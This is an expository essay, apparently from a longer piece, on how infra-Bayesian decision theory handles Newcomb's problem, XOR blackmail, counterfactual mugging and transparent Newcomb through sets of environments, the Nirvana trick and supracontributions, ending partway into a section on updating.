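# Newcomb-like problems and updateless behaviour in infra-Bayesian decision theory

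## Predictors, policies and worst-case choice: the background

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief and choice for agents whose world is too complicated for them to describe exactly. A Bayesian hypothesis is a single rule that fixes the probability of everything the agent might observe, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such rules. The infra-Bayesian agent picks the plan whose worst result across the set is least bad. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor, introduced the theory in a series of posts that began in August 2020. They claimed from the start that their agent also does well in a family of older puzzles where somebody predicts the agent's behaviour and acts on the prediction. The best known of these is Newcomb's problem.

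### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and Box B is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take Box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor, usually called Omega, has already put the million in Box B if it expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. William Newcomb, a physicist, devised the puzzle in 1960, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Omega's accuracy varies between versions. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a predictor that has been right 99% of the time, while the infra-Bayesian treatments mostly assume that Omega never errs.

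Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on its choosing that act, so correlations between an act and an outcome count even if the act doesn't cause the outcome. A CDT agent takes both boxes because nothing can now change what is in Box B, and two-boxing brings $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. An EDT agent takes only Box B because one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz calculates these conditional expected values for an agent who is 95% confident that the prediction is right, and gets £950,000 for one-boxing and £51,000 for two-boxing.

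Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem after more than fifty years. Schwarz gives the two-boxers a good argument, which is that a friend who had seen inside Box B and wished you well would tell you to take both boxes, whether she had seen a million dollars or nothing. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who one-boxes leaves rich. Two-boxers answer that the million was already in the box before those people chose, so they had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum.

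### The other problems

In XOR blackmail (XOR means "exclusive or"), the EDT agent does badly. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, part of a tutorial sequence by Brittany Gelb, gives a version in which an agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would do $1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the agent will do. He sends a letter if and only if what it states is true. The letter states that exactly one of two things is the case: there are no termites and the agent will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and the agent will not pay.

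An EDT agent pays because paying is evidence that the house is sound, while a CDT agent refuses because paying has no effect on whether there are termites. Refusing is the better policy. An agent who pays such letters gets one whenever the house is sound, which is 99% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent who refuses gets the letter only when there are termites, so its expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Both agents have termites equally often, but the one who pays loses $990 more on average.

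In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay. Yet before the toss, the expected gain for an agent who would pay is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with nothing for one who would refuse. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy used a prize of $1 million, which raises the payer's expected gain to $499,950.

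Transparent Newcomb has the same payoffs as the original problem, but both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether Box B is full before it chooses. The problem has two versions, which differ in what Omega predicts. In the empty-box-dependent version, Omega leaves Box B empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes if it saw Box B empty. In the full-box-dependent version, Omega fills Box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only Box B if it saw that box full. A plan must therefore specify a choice for each case, and π(i,j) denotes the plan that takes i boxes if the agent sees Box B empty and j boxes if the agent sees it full. With a perfect predictor, the four plans have the following payoffs.

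| Plan | Empty-box-dependent | Full-box-dependent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π(1,1) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| π(1,2) | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| π(2,1) | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| π(2,2) | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under π(1,2) in the right-hand column, Omega foresees that the agent would take both boxes if Box B were full, so it leaves Box B empty. The agent sees the empty box, takes it alone as planned, and gets nothing. An agent with this policy therefore never sees a full Box B. Gelb's post also has a noisy variant of the full-box-dependent version, in which Omega fills Box B with some probability ε even for an agent who would take both.

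In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a man is stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her on arrival, and she has no way to collect if he changes his mind. He would gladly pay to avoid being left there, but once he is in town he has already had the ride, so paying gains him nothing. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, agents who follow their own theory do better in this problem than both CDT and EDT agents.

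### Observations that depend on the policy

In each of these puzzles somebody reacts to what the agent would do, sometimes in a situation that never comes about. A few definitions make this exact. A *history* is a sequence of alternating actions and observations. A *policy* is a complete rule saying which action to take after every possible sequence of observations, so π(1,2) above is a policy. An *environment* is a rule that takes the history so far and the agent's current action, and gives the probabilities of the next observation:

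μ : (A × O)* × A → ΔO

Here A is the set of actions, O the set of observations, (A × O)* the set of finite histories, and ΔO the set of probability distributions over O. The policy is not an input.

That omission is harmless when the world responds only to what the agent has done, but it means that a single environment cannot represent XOR blackmail. There, the letter arrives with probability 0.99 for an agent who would pay and 0.01 for one who would not, before the two have acted differently. An environment can assign only one probability to the letter's arrival at that point.

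Counterfactual mugging shows why the missing input matters. Suppose an environment gives the $10,000 after tails with probability p. Omega asks for money only after heads, so payers and refusers have the same history when the coin lands tails, and p must be the same for both. Refusing is then worth 0.5 × p × $10,000, and paying is worth $50 less for every value of p. Spreading belief over many environments doesn't change this, because a weighted average of environments is itself an environment with its own p. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all environments will therefore refuse in a single play, whatever its prior.

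The original Newcomb problem is unusual in that an ordinary environment can represent it. Box B is opaque, so the agent observes the money only after it has acted, and the environment can pair one-boxing with $1 million and two-boxing with $1,000. This doesn't work with transparent boxes, because the agent sees the contents before it acts.

Gelb's post repairs the omission by adding the policy as an input. A policy-dependent environment is a rule

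ν : Π × O^{<H} → ΔO

where Π is the set of policies, H is a fixed horizon (the number of steps in one play), and O^{<H} is the set of observation sequences shorter than H. Together with a loss function, which gives each completed history a number from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), this makes a *Newcombian problem*. Each policy then yields a probability distribution over completed histories, and the optimal policy is the one with the lowest expected loss. (Utility is 1 minus loss.) This definition takes a side in the old quarrel. It scores each policy together with the predictions that the policy would attract, and a two-boxer who thinks that Omega merely rewards irrational people has no reason to accept the scoring.

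### Updateless choice

An agent is *updateless* if, after an observation, it still follows the policy it judged best before observing anything. Its action can depend on what it observes, as with π(1,2), which prescribes different actions for a full box and an empty one. But the agent doesn't reconsider which policy is best when an observation rules out some possibilities.

Newcomb's problem is a poor test of updatelessness, since an EDT agent one-boxes without being updateless. At the moment of choice, the million may still be in the box, and one-boxing is still evidence that it is. In counterfactual mugging, once the coin has landed heads, the agent knows that it cannot get the $10,000 and that paying will leave it $100 poorer. The only reason to pay comes from the branch that did not happen. To pay, the agent must act on the expected value of paying as calculated before the toss (+$4,950)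 rather than after it (−$100). An agent that recalculates its best act from what it now knows will keep the money.

Kosoy told Filan that CDT and EDT agents would commit in advance to paying if they had a way to bind themselves. Without one, their decision procedures would not lead them to pay when the time came. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent would readily accept a contract to one-box, provided it took effect before the prediction.

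Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether the agent should pay if it has not committed to paying. Someone who refuses can grant that a commitment would have been worth making, but add that the agent never made one. Those who favour paying reply that a way of choosing is defective if one would want to override it in advance. The two sides disagree about whether to judge the choice from before the toss or after it, and the payoffs alone don't settle that.

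### Sets of environments and the worst case

Kosoy and Appel started from a different problem. Their main target was what learning theorists call the non-realizable case, where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. Theorems about Bayesian learning usually assume that it is. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the opening post of Gelb's sequence, shows how badly learning can go when it is not. An agent watches a series of coin flips and assumes that they are independent tosses of one coin with a fixed bias. But the series runs one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling each time. The agent's estimate never settles. At the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just been coming up, and that side then does not appear at all in the next run.

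For a real agent this situation is almost unavoidable. The world contains the agent and much else, and an agent cannot work with a hypothesis that takes more computation than it has. It can hope to describe some feature of the world correctly and leave the rest unspecified. Kosoy's example for Filan was an infinite string of bits in which every other bit is zero. A single probability distribution must also assign probabilities to the remaining bits. The set of all distributions that put zeros in those places allows the other bits to follow any pattern or none.

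So an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, or for an agent that acts, a set of environments. Since the agent has no probabilities for the members of the set, it cannot average over them. It assumes the worst instead. Kosoy and Appel give the name Murphy to whatever picks the worst environment for the agent's policy. If E is the set, the agent chooses the policy π that makes

max over μ in E of the expected loss of π in μ

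as small as possible.

Suppose an agent may bet on a coin and knows only that the probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A won bet has loss 0, a lost bet has loss 1, and declining to bet has a guaranteed loss of 0.55. If the agent bets on heads, Murphy sets the probability of heads to 0.4, and the expected loss is 0.6. If it bets on tails, Murphy sets the probability to 0.6, and the expected loss is the same. Both bets are worse than declining, so the agent declines. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the interval would put the expected loss of either bet at 0.5, and would bet. Murphy's choice of coin depends on what the agent has decided to do.

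Choosing heads or tails at random would bring the expected loss to 0.5 whatever bias Murphy picked, but Diffractor and Vanessa allow only deterministic policies in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They treat a randomising device as part of the environment, where it might be biased or others might be able to inspect it. The agent can use such a device, but it gets the full benefit only if every environment in its set supplies a fair one that is independent of the coin.

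An agent that assumes the worst may have no basis for choosing between policies, because the worst that can happen is usually that everybody dies. The theory partly solves this by letting the agent hold ordinary probabilities over several hypotheses, each of them a set. Suppose it gives 95% to the coin game above and 5% to the hypothesis that anything at all may happen, including a meteor strike. Under the meteor hypothesis, the worst case has loss 1 for every policy, which adds 0.05 to the score of each option. Betting then scores 0.62 and declining about 0.57, so the ranking doesn't change. This solution works only if the agent assigns a probability to the meteor hypothesis. In the discussion under the 2020 post, one reader imagined an agent that had no probability for the meteor but still had a few things worth doing if it came, such as saying goodbye to people. The reply conceded that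 such an agent would spend its time on goodbyes. The agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on which uncertainties the modeller expresses as probabilities and which as sets.

A predictor is a special case of a world too complex to model. Suppose Omega can model an agent called Bob without error. Bob cannot model Omega equally well, because his model would have to include a complete model of himself. The opening post of Gelb's sequence illustrates this with a bet. There are two independent yes-or-no questions, each with probability 1/2 of "yes", and Omega picks which one to ask. Bob may decline to bet, or bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. He assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth, values the bet at +$0.05, and accepts. But Omega knows the answers and can foresee Bob's bets, so it asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob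 would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so his real expectation is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475 a round. An infra-Bayesian agent whose set covers every way Omega might pick the question finds that every pattern of bets has a negative worst case, so it declines.

Earning the million in transparent Newcomb is harder than declining a rigged bet, because the agent has to benefit from the prediction as well as avoid being harmed by it. Kosoy and Appel took on this harder task in their first post, which LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page dates to 26 August 2020. One of their three requirements for a theory of worst-case choice over environments was that it should cover problems in which the environment depends on what the agent would do. *Belief functions and decision theory* followed a day later and covered the mathematics. Kosoy and Appel now send newcomers to Gelb's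 sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which has simpler notation. In the later interview with Filan, Kosoy claimed that the theory solved such problems, "or at least a very large class" of them.

Each environment in a set responds only to actions and past observations, just as a single environment would, but Murphy considers the whole policy before choosing among them. The policy can therefore affect which environment the agent ends up in, and Kosoy and Appel used this dependence to encode a predictor in the set.

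## How a predictor is written as a set of environments

Kosoy and Appel begin with a policy-dependent environment ν, which takes the agent's whole policy as an input, and turn it into a set of ordinary environments that don't. They make one environment for every policy that Omega might have predicted, and Murphy chooses among them.

### One environment for each prediction

Let π′ be a policy that Omega might have predicted. Let h be the history so far, o the observations in it, and a the agent's current action. The environment with π′ built in is

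μ_π′(h, a) = ν(π′, o), if a = π′(o)

μ_π′(h, a) = Nirvana with probability 1, if a ≠ π′(o)

Nirvana is a fictitious observation that ends the history and is at least as good for the agent as anything that could really happen. In μ_π′, as long as the agent acts as π′ prescribes, it gets the observations that an agent with policy π′ would get. The first time it deviates, it goes to Nirvana. The definition of μ_π′ includes the predicted policy π′ only as a constant, like the $1,000 in Box A, and doesn't include the agent's real policy. So each observation depends only on the history and the current action, as it must in an ordinary environment.

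The agent's hypothesis is the set of all these environments. Newcomb's problem has two, and the agent can face either one whichever policy it follows.

| Agent's policy | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy picks the worst outcome for the agent and therefore avoids Nirvana. In each row, that leaves only the cell where the prediction is right. The agent compares these two worst cases and takes Box B alone. Murphy picks accurate predictions because a wrong one would send the agent to Nirvana, although the definition of Murphy doesn't require accuracy.

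Without Nirvana, the same set would lead the agent to take both boxes. Suppose the two Nirvana cells held the ordinary payoffs from the boxes instead. A one-boxer mispredicted as a two-boxer would get nothing, and a two-boxer mispredicted as a one-boxer would get $1,001,000. Murphy would then leave Box B empty in both rows, so the worst case would be $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

Omega's mistakes are part of ν, unlike Murphy's mispredictions. If Omega is right only 99% of the time, a one-boxer gets $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 and nothing with probability 0.01, while a two-boxer gets $1,000 with probability 0.99 and $1,001,000 with probability 0.01. The agent still reaches Nirvana only when it acts against the policy π′ that ν took as its input, so Murphy again does best to match the agent's policy. The agent then compares an expected $990,000 for one-boxing with $11,000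 for two-boxing.

The construction relies on policies being deterministic. If π′ made the choice between one box and two a coin toss, either action would be compatible with it, so no single action could show that the prediction was wrong.

Representing a predictor this way also produces very large sets of environments. Transparent Newcomb needs only four, one for each π(i,j). But with two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, the agent must choose after each of 1,023 observation sequences. That gives 2^1023 policies, each with its own environment. The set precisely defines the hypothesis that there is a predictor, but no computer could list all its members.

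The agent reaches Nirvana only by taking an action that π′ rules out in a situation that actually occurs. If π′ is wrong only about what the agent would do in a situation that never occurs, Murphy can exploit the error without sending the agent to Nirvana, which is why the construction fails for some problems.

Appel's 2020 post *Belief functions and decision theory* describes such a hypothesis as a function of the policy. Running a policy π in each environment in the set gives a set of probability distributions over histories, one for each prediction Murphy might use. Appel calls the map from each policy to its set a *belief function*, and allows the distributions to carry weights. The policy is again an input to the map, but the map is now built from a set of environments that have no access to the policy.

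### How good Nirvana has to be

Appel considers valuing Nirvana either as infinite reward or as a reward of 1, the ordinary maximum, at every step from then on. The important question in both cases is whether Murphy loses more by sending the agent to Nirvana than Murphy gains by mispredicting the agent.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with the total scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. Let a wrong prediction cost the agent C in expected utility through its effects elsewhere, and let it come to light with probability p at step t. Without Nirvana the agent would have got an average reward of v from that step on. If Nirvana is worth 1 forever, being mispredicted gains the agent

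p × γ^t × (1 − v)

and Murphy has a reason to predict correctly only if this is more than C.

When p is small or t is large, the agent's gain may well be too small to stop Murphy from using a wrong prediction. If the exposing situation comes up at once but with a probability of only 0.01, the agent gains at most 0.01, so Murphy will use a wrong prediction that makes the agent lose 0.05 elsewhere. If the exposing situation is certain to come up but only at step 500, and γ is 0.99, the gain is below 0.007. Appel therefore limits this version to problems where the predictor forecasts what the agent would do in situations that are neither very improbable nor very far off.

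Infinite reward removes both restrictions, because any positive chance of Nirvana, however distant, outweighs every finite harm. If the probability is exactly zero, Nirvana is still no deterrent, because the agent gets no reward from a situation that never arises.

Appel thought a reward of 1 forever was mathematically cleaner and fit learning theory better, but used infinite reward in the post. Appel wanted to reproduce as much of updateless decision theory (UDT) as possible, and more of its problems can be encoded with infinite reward.

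This choice makes the mathematics more awkward because the general theory uses measures that can assign negative amounts to some outcomes. If a measure assigned a negative amount to Nirvana, the infinite reward there would become an infinite loss. Murphy would always choose that measure, so the agent would expect minus infinity whatever it did. Appel therefore has to forbid negative amounts on Nirvana, which causes small complications throughout the post.

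With infinite reward, Nirvana also drops out of the calculation. Every distribution that gives it positive probability has infinite expected reward, so Murphy never picks one. The worst case for a policy is therefore the worst of the distributions in its set that give Nirvana zero probability. Appel writes the expectation this way, as a minimum over the Nirvana-free part of the set.

### Missing probability instead of Nirvana

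Gelb's post on fuzzy infra-Bayesianism presents a later version without Nirvana. When the agent contradicts the prediction, the probability of that branch vanishes.

For this Gelb needs distributions that may sum to less than 1. A *contribution* on a finite set X is a function θ that gives each element of X a number between 0 and 1, with a total of at most 1. Its expected loss is the usual sum,

E_θ[L] = Σ θ(x) L(x), over all x in X.

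Suppose θ gives probability 0.3 to an outcome with loss 1 and 0.5 to an outcome with loss 0.2. The expected loss is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The missing 0.2 of probability adds nothing to the sum, so it has the same effect as an outcome with loss 0, the best possible loss. Gelb interprets this missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction.

A hypothesis is then a set of contributions, and its expected loss is the largest expected loss of any member, since Murphy picks the member. Gelb requires the set to be closed and convex, to include the contribution that is zero everywhere, and to include, along with any contribution, every contribution obtained by lowering some of its numbers. She calls such a set a *supracontribution*. These requirements simplify the mathematics without changing any decision, because the added contributions never raise the largest expected loss. Lowering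 a number cannot raise a contribution's expected loss, and a mixture of two contributions cannot have a higher expected loss than the worse of the two.

The word "fuzzy" refers to degrees of membership, whereas an ordinary set of distributions either contains a given distribution or doesn't. A supracontribution contains a distribution to degree p if p is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which the set includes that distribution multiplied by p. At degree 1, Murphy can use the distribution unscaled. At degree 0.01, Murphy can use it only after its probabilities are multiplied by 0.01.

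Gelb then describes the predictor by modifying a standard model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the world has a hidden state. Each action moves the world at random to a new state, and the agent sees only a signal that depends on the state. In a *supra-POMDP*, each state and action lead to a set of contributions over next states, and Murphy chooses one.

For a Newcombian problem, the hidden state consists of a predicted policy π′ and the observations so far in the current episode (one complete play of the problem). At the start of an episode, when there are no observations yet, Murphy may choose any π′. At each later step, one of three rules applies.

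| Situation | What happens next |
| --- | --- |
| The action matches π′ | π′ stays in the state, and ν(π′, o) gives the probabilities of the next observation |
| The action contradicts π′ | The only contribution available is zero everywhere, so the branch loses all its probability |
| The episode has ended | The observations are cleared, and Murphy may choose any prediction for the next episode |

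Because π′ stays in the state until the episode ends, Murphy cannot change the prediction after seeing what the agent does. Gelb calls a complete rule for Murphy's choices a copolicy. A copolicy determines the probability of each observation from past actions and observations alone, though these probabilities may sum to less than 1. The supra-POMDP is therefore still a set of environments without access to the agent's policy, as in the version with Nirvana.

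In a single episode, missing probability has the same effect as a Nirvana with loss 0. Over several episodes, its effect is somewhat stronger. Suppose an agent has a loss of 1 in the first episode and contradicts Murphy's prediction in the second. If Nirvana only brings good outcomes from then on, the first loss still counts and the mean loss is 0.5. With contributions, the whole history loses its probability, including the first episode, so its mean loss counts as 0. But the penalty for mispredicting is still finite, and it can be too small if the contradiction is very unlikely.

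### Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail in numbers

For Newcomb's problem, Gelb assigns a loss of 0 to leaving with $1 million and 1 to leaving with $1,000. The other two amounts, $0 and $1,001,000, need no loss because a player could leave with them only if the prediction were wrong.

Suppose the agent one-boxes. If Murphy predicted one-boxing, the agent gets the million and the loss is 0. If Murphy predicted two-boxing, the agent's action contradicts the prediction, all the probability disappears, and the expected loss is again 0. The worst case is max{0, 0} = 0. Now suppose the agent two-boxes. If Murphy predicted one-boxing, the action contradicts the prediction and the expected loss is 0. If Murphy predicted two-boxing, the agent gets $1,000 and the loss is 1. The worst case is max{0, 1} = 1. One-boxing has the lower worst-case loss, so the agent one-boxes.

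A one-boxer scores 0 whether or not the prediction is correct, so Murphy has no reason to prefer the correct one. Such ties can occur when the penalty is finite, and this one is harmless because it doesn't change the agent's score.

In XOR blackmail, the contradiction removes only part of the probability. Gelb assigns a loss of 0 to losing nothing, 0.001 to losing $1,000 and 1 to losing $1 million. An agent predicted to pay gets the letter when the house is sound (probability 0.99), and one predicted to refuse gets it when there are termites (probability 0.01).

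| Agent's policy | Murphy predicts "pay" | Murphy predicts "refuse" | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0.99 × 0 = 0, with 0.01 missing | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, with 0.99 missing | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose the agent's policy is to pay, but Murphy predicts that it will refuse. With probability 0.99 the house is sound, no letter comes, and the agent loses nothing. With probability 0.01 there are termites and the letter arrives. The agent then pays, contradicting the prediction, so this branch's 0.01 of probability is removed, along with the termite damage. The supracontribution for paying therefore contains a contribution that puts 0.99 on "no letter, no damage" and nothing on any other outcome. Its expected loss is 0, so Murphy instead predicts correctly, which gives an expected loss of 0.01099.

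Far more of the probability disappears when Murphy predicts that a refuser will pay. With probability 0.99, the house is sound and the letter comes. The agent refuses, which contradicts the prediction, so the 0.99 disappears. With probability 0.01, there are termites and no letter. The agent then has no demand to refuse, so it cannot show that the prediction was wrong, and it suffers the full loss of 1. The total loss, weighted by probability, is 0.01, the same as when Murphy predicts correctly.

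The agent refuses to pay because its worst-case loss is 0.01 if it refuses and 0.01099 if it pays. Each unit of loss is worth $1 million, so the difference of 0.00099 is the $990 by which payers do worse on average. Gelb notes that the same ranking holds for any number of episodes. Gelb also notes that in both problems the agent's worst-case loss equals what the best policy would lose against a real Omega.

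The agent would refuse to pay even without the rule about contradictions. If nothing disappeared and mispredicted agents simply bore the physical consequences, a payer taken for a refuser would have termites 1% of the time and would then also pay the blackmailer, for an expected cost of 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010. Murphy would still choose the correct prediction, which costs the payer an expected $10,990. The refuser would lose an expected $10,000 under either prediction, so refusing would still be better. In XOR blackmail, comparing whole policies before knowing whether a letter will come is enough to make the agent refuse. In Newcomb's problem, however, the agent would two-box without the rule.

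### Does the trick only return what was put in?

In the comments on David Matolcsi's critical review of infra-Bayesianism, a reader objected that the Nirvana trick contributes nothing. The modeller assigns infinite utility by hand to the cases where Omega is wrong, then takes a minimum that ignores them. The reader asked why one shouldn't simply cross those cases out. In the reader's view, the infinite utility would be informative if it arose from the theory, but the modeller adds it to get a known answer. The theory therefore only appears to reach a decision, when "we just got out what we put in". The reader also thought that the theory's failure in a version of transparent Newcomb supported this objection.

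Much of this is right about the version with infinite reward, where the minimum over the Nirvana-free distributions is exactly a crossing-out. The result in Newcomb's problem is also not new. Under another post, a reader suggested that an agent using this procedure is equivalent to an EDT agent that assigns zero probability to Omega being wrong. The respondent agreed for Newcomb's problem, but gave counterfactual mugging as a case where the two agents act differently.

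Kosoy gave two answers to the reader who commented on Matolcsi's review. One was that the fictitious reward, Nirvana, is unnecessary, since with contributions the modeller can set the transition probabilities to zero when the agent contradicts the prediction. Kosoy called this a detail, and alone it doesn't answer the objection, because the modeller still writes down by hand that a wrong prediction leads to a contradiction. It does make the device look less arbitrary, as the theory needs weighted distributions anyway. Updating an ordinary set of distributions on an observation generally produces something that is no longer an ordinary set. In a later comment on the 2020 introduction, Appel made the stronger claim that the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows when the mathematics is at its most elegant.

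Kosoy's other answer was that Newcomb-like problems matter because they show where formal theories of agency go wrong. On this view, CDT and EDT are too simple to be the theories under test, since both assume that the agent already knows how the world works, in whatever form suits the theory. A real agent has to learn this. The proper comparison is therefore with reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its behaviour from the rewards it receives, and the proper test is to let a learner play such a game many times. Kosoy said that classical reinforcement learners fail to reach the optimal reward in arbitrary repeated games of this kind, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it if the game is pseudocausal, meaning roughly that any harmful misprediction has some chance of being exposed. She added that infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning is a standard for algorithms to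 meet and not yet a particular algorithm.

The reader accepted that CDT and EDT take knowledge of the world for granted, but thought the philosophical disagreement was too deep to be worth pursuing much further.

Kosoy's second answer seems to me the important one, and it concedes a good deal. An agent that already has ν can calculate the expected loss of each policy directly and choose the lowest. It doesn't need Murphy, Nirvana or missing probability, and at best the construction returns the same policy. So a one-shot calculation like the two above can show that the encoding is faithful to the problem, but not that it is useful. The same limit applies to the Newcomb test that *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports for its own implementation, because the agent's world model already contained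 the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy and there was nothing to learn.

The encoding is useful when the agent doesn't know which problem it faces. Because ν is now a set of ordinary environments, the agent can consider it alongside other hypotheses, with and without predictors, and use experience to choose among them. The modeller still supplies the hypotheses and the rule about contradictions, but doesn't have to tell the agent that its world contains an Omega. The original Newcomb problem is still a weak test, because an ordinary environment can represent it, and Kosoy acknowledged that a classical reinforcement learner also learns to one-box when it plays repeatedly.

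### Best-case choice with the opposite penalty

In the discussion under the introductory post, a reader who was preparing a summary of the theory for the Alignment Newsletter asked whether the agent has to assume the worst if Murphy predicts correctly only to keep it out of Nirvana. The reader saw nothing in the results that forced worst-case choice, and asked whether the agent would behave the same way in Newcomb's problem if it assumed the best environment in the set and a wrong prediction brought a reward of minus infinity.

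Kosoy agreed that it would. For a one-boxer, the best case is the larger of $1,000,000 and minus infinity, which is $1,000,000. For a two-boxer, it is the larger of minus infinity and $1,000, which is $1,000, so the agent one-boxes, as before.

A misprediction must be worth plus infinity under worst-case choice and minus infinity under best-case choice. Appel at first took the proposal to combine minus infinity with worst-case choice, and warned against it. Murphy would then mispredict every time, so every policy would be worth minus infinity and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another. Combining plus infinity with best-case choice fails in the same way, because every policy would be worth plus infinity.

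The agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because the environment is chosen after the policy and in a way that avoids contradictions. Pessimism isn't the cause, since each policy has only one environment left once the penalty has removed the wrong predictions, and the best and worst environments are then the same.

The equivalence may not hold when the penalty is finite. The mirror image of Gelb's rule would count missing probability as a loss of 1 and let the agent assume the best prediction. In Newcomb's problem this still favours one-boxing. In XOR blackmail, a payer mistakenly predicted to refuse would have a loss of 0 with probability 0.99 and a loss of 1 with probability 0.01, giving an expected loss of 0.01. An optimistic payer would assume this prediction, because the correct one gives a loss of 0.01099. The refuser's best case is also 0.01, so the agent would be indifferent between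 paying and refusing. An infinite penalty would restore the right answer, because both wrong predictions carry some chance of contradiction and the agent would assume neither.

Kosoy defended worst-case choice by the guarantee it gives a learning agent, an argument unrelated to predictors. If the agent can learn a class of hypotheses and the true environment fits one of them, an agent that puts enough weight on the future will get at least the expected utility that the hypothesis guarantees. Best-case choice gives no comparable guarantee. In the earlier betting example, where the probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, an optimist would bet on heads, expecting a loss of 0.4, rather than decline and lose 0.55. If the true probability is 0.4, the bet has an expected loss of 0.6. A pessimist would decline, knowing that the loss will be 0.55 whatever the true probability is.

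## Why the agent still pays after the coin has landed: updating without losing the plan

The calculations for Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail compare policies before anything has happened. That is enough to find a good plan, but the agent must also carry it out later, when it knows more. In counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, it seems to have no reason to pay.

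### Choosing before the toss

Gelb assigns a loss of 0 to gaining $10,000 and a loss of 1 to losing $100. If no money changes hands, the loss is 1 − 100/10,100, or about 0.990. If Murphy predicts correctly, an agent that pays has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Under the same condition, an agent that refuses has a loss of about 0.990 whichever way the coin lands. Murphy may also predict wrongly, so there are four cases.

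| Agent's policy | Murphy predicts "pay" | Murphy predicts "refuse" | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495, with 0.5 missing | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × 0 = 0, with 0.5 missing | 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

Suppose the agent's policy is to pay and Murphy predicts that it will refuse. On tails the agent gets nothing, for a loss of 0.990. On heads it pays, which contradicts the prediction, so that half of the probability disappears along with the $100 loss. The expected loss is 0.495, slightly less than Murphy gets by predicting correctly. If the agent's policy is to refuse and Murphy predicts that it will pay, the agent gets $10,000 on tails and the heads branch disappears, so the expected loss is 0. Wrong predictions therefore don't change the worst case for either policy, and the agent plans to pay.

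The margin in the first row is narrow, and it depends on the coin. Suppose heads had a probability of only 0.1. A correctly predicted payer would have an expected loss of 0.1, but Murphy could predict a refusal, give up only a tenth of the probability, and inflict a loss of 0.9 × 0.990 = 0.891. The agent would still pay, because refusing would give a loss of 0.990, but its worst-case loss would be far higher than the 0.1 it would really face against Omega. This doesn't happen if Nirvana has infinite reward, as in Appel's 2020 definition of updates and the calculations below.

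### After the coin lands heads

An update is easier to follow in utilities, which are 1 minus the loss. Gaining $10,000 has utility 1, no change has utility 0.0099, and losing $100 has utility 0. Before the toss, paying has an expected utility of 0.5 and refusing has 0.0099.

Now the coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the money. A Bayesian agent discards every history that begins with tails and doubles the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. After this update, paying has utility 0 and refusing has utility 0.0099, so the agent refuses, even though its plan already covered this case.

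An agent is *dynamically consistent* if its later rankings of what to do next agree with the rankings it made in advance. The Bayesian agent in this example is not. One remedy is to have the agent choose a policy once and follow it without reconsidering. Kosoy and Appel instead changed how the agent updates, so that it can reconsider after every observation and still prefer its original plan.

### An update that keeps the other branch

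Appel's rule keeps two pieces of information that conditioning discards. The first is how probable the observed history was under each policy, which is lost when the agent scales the remaining probabilities back up to 1. The second is what the agent would have received if something else had happened.

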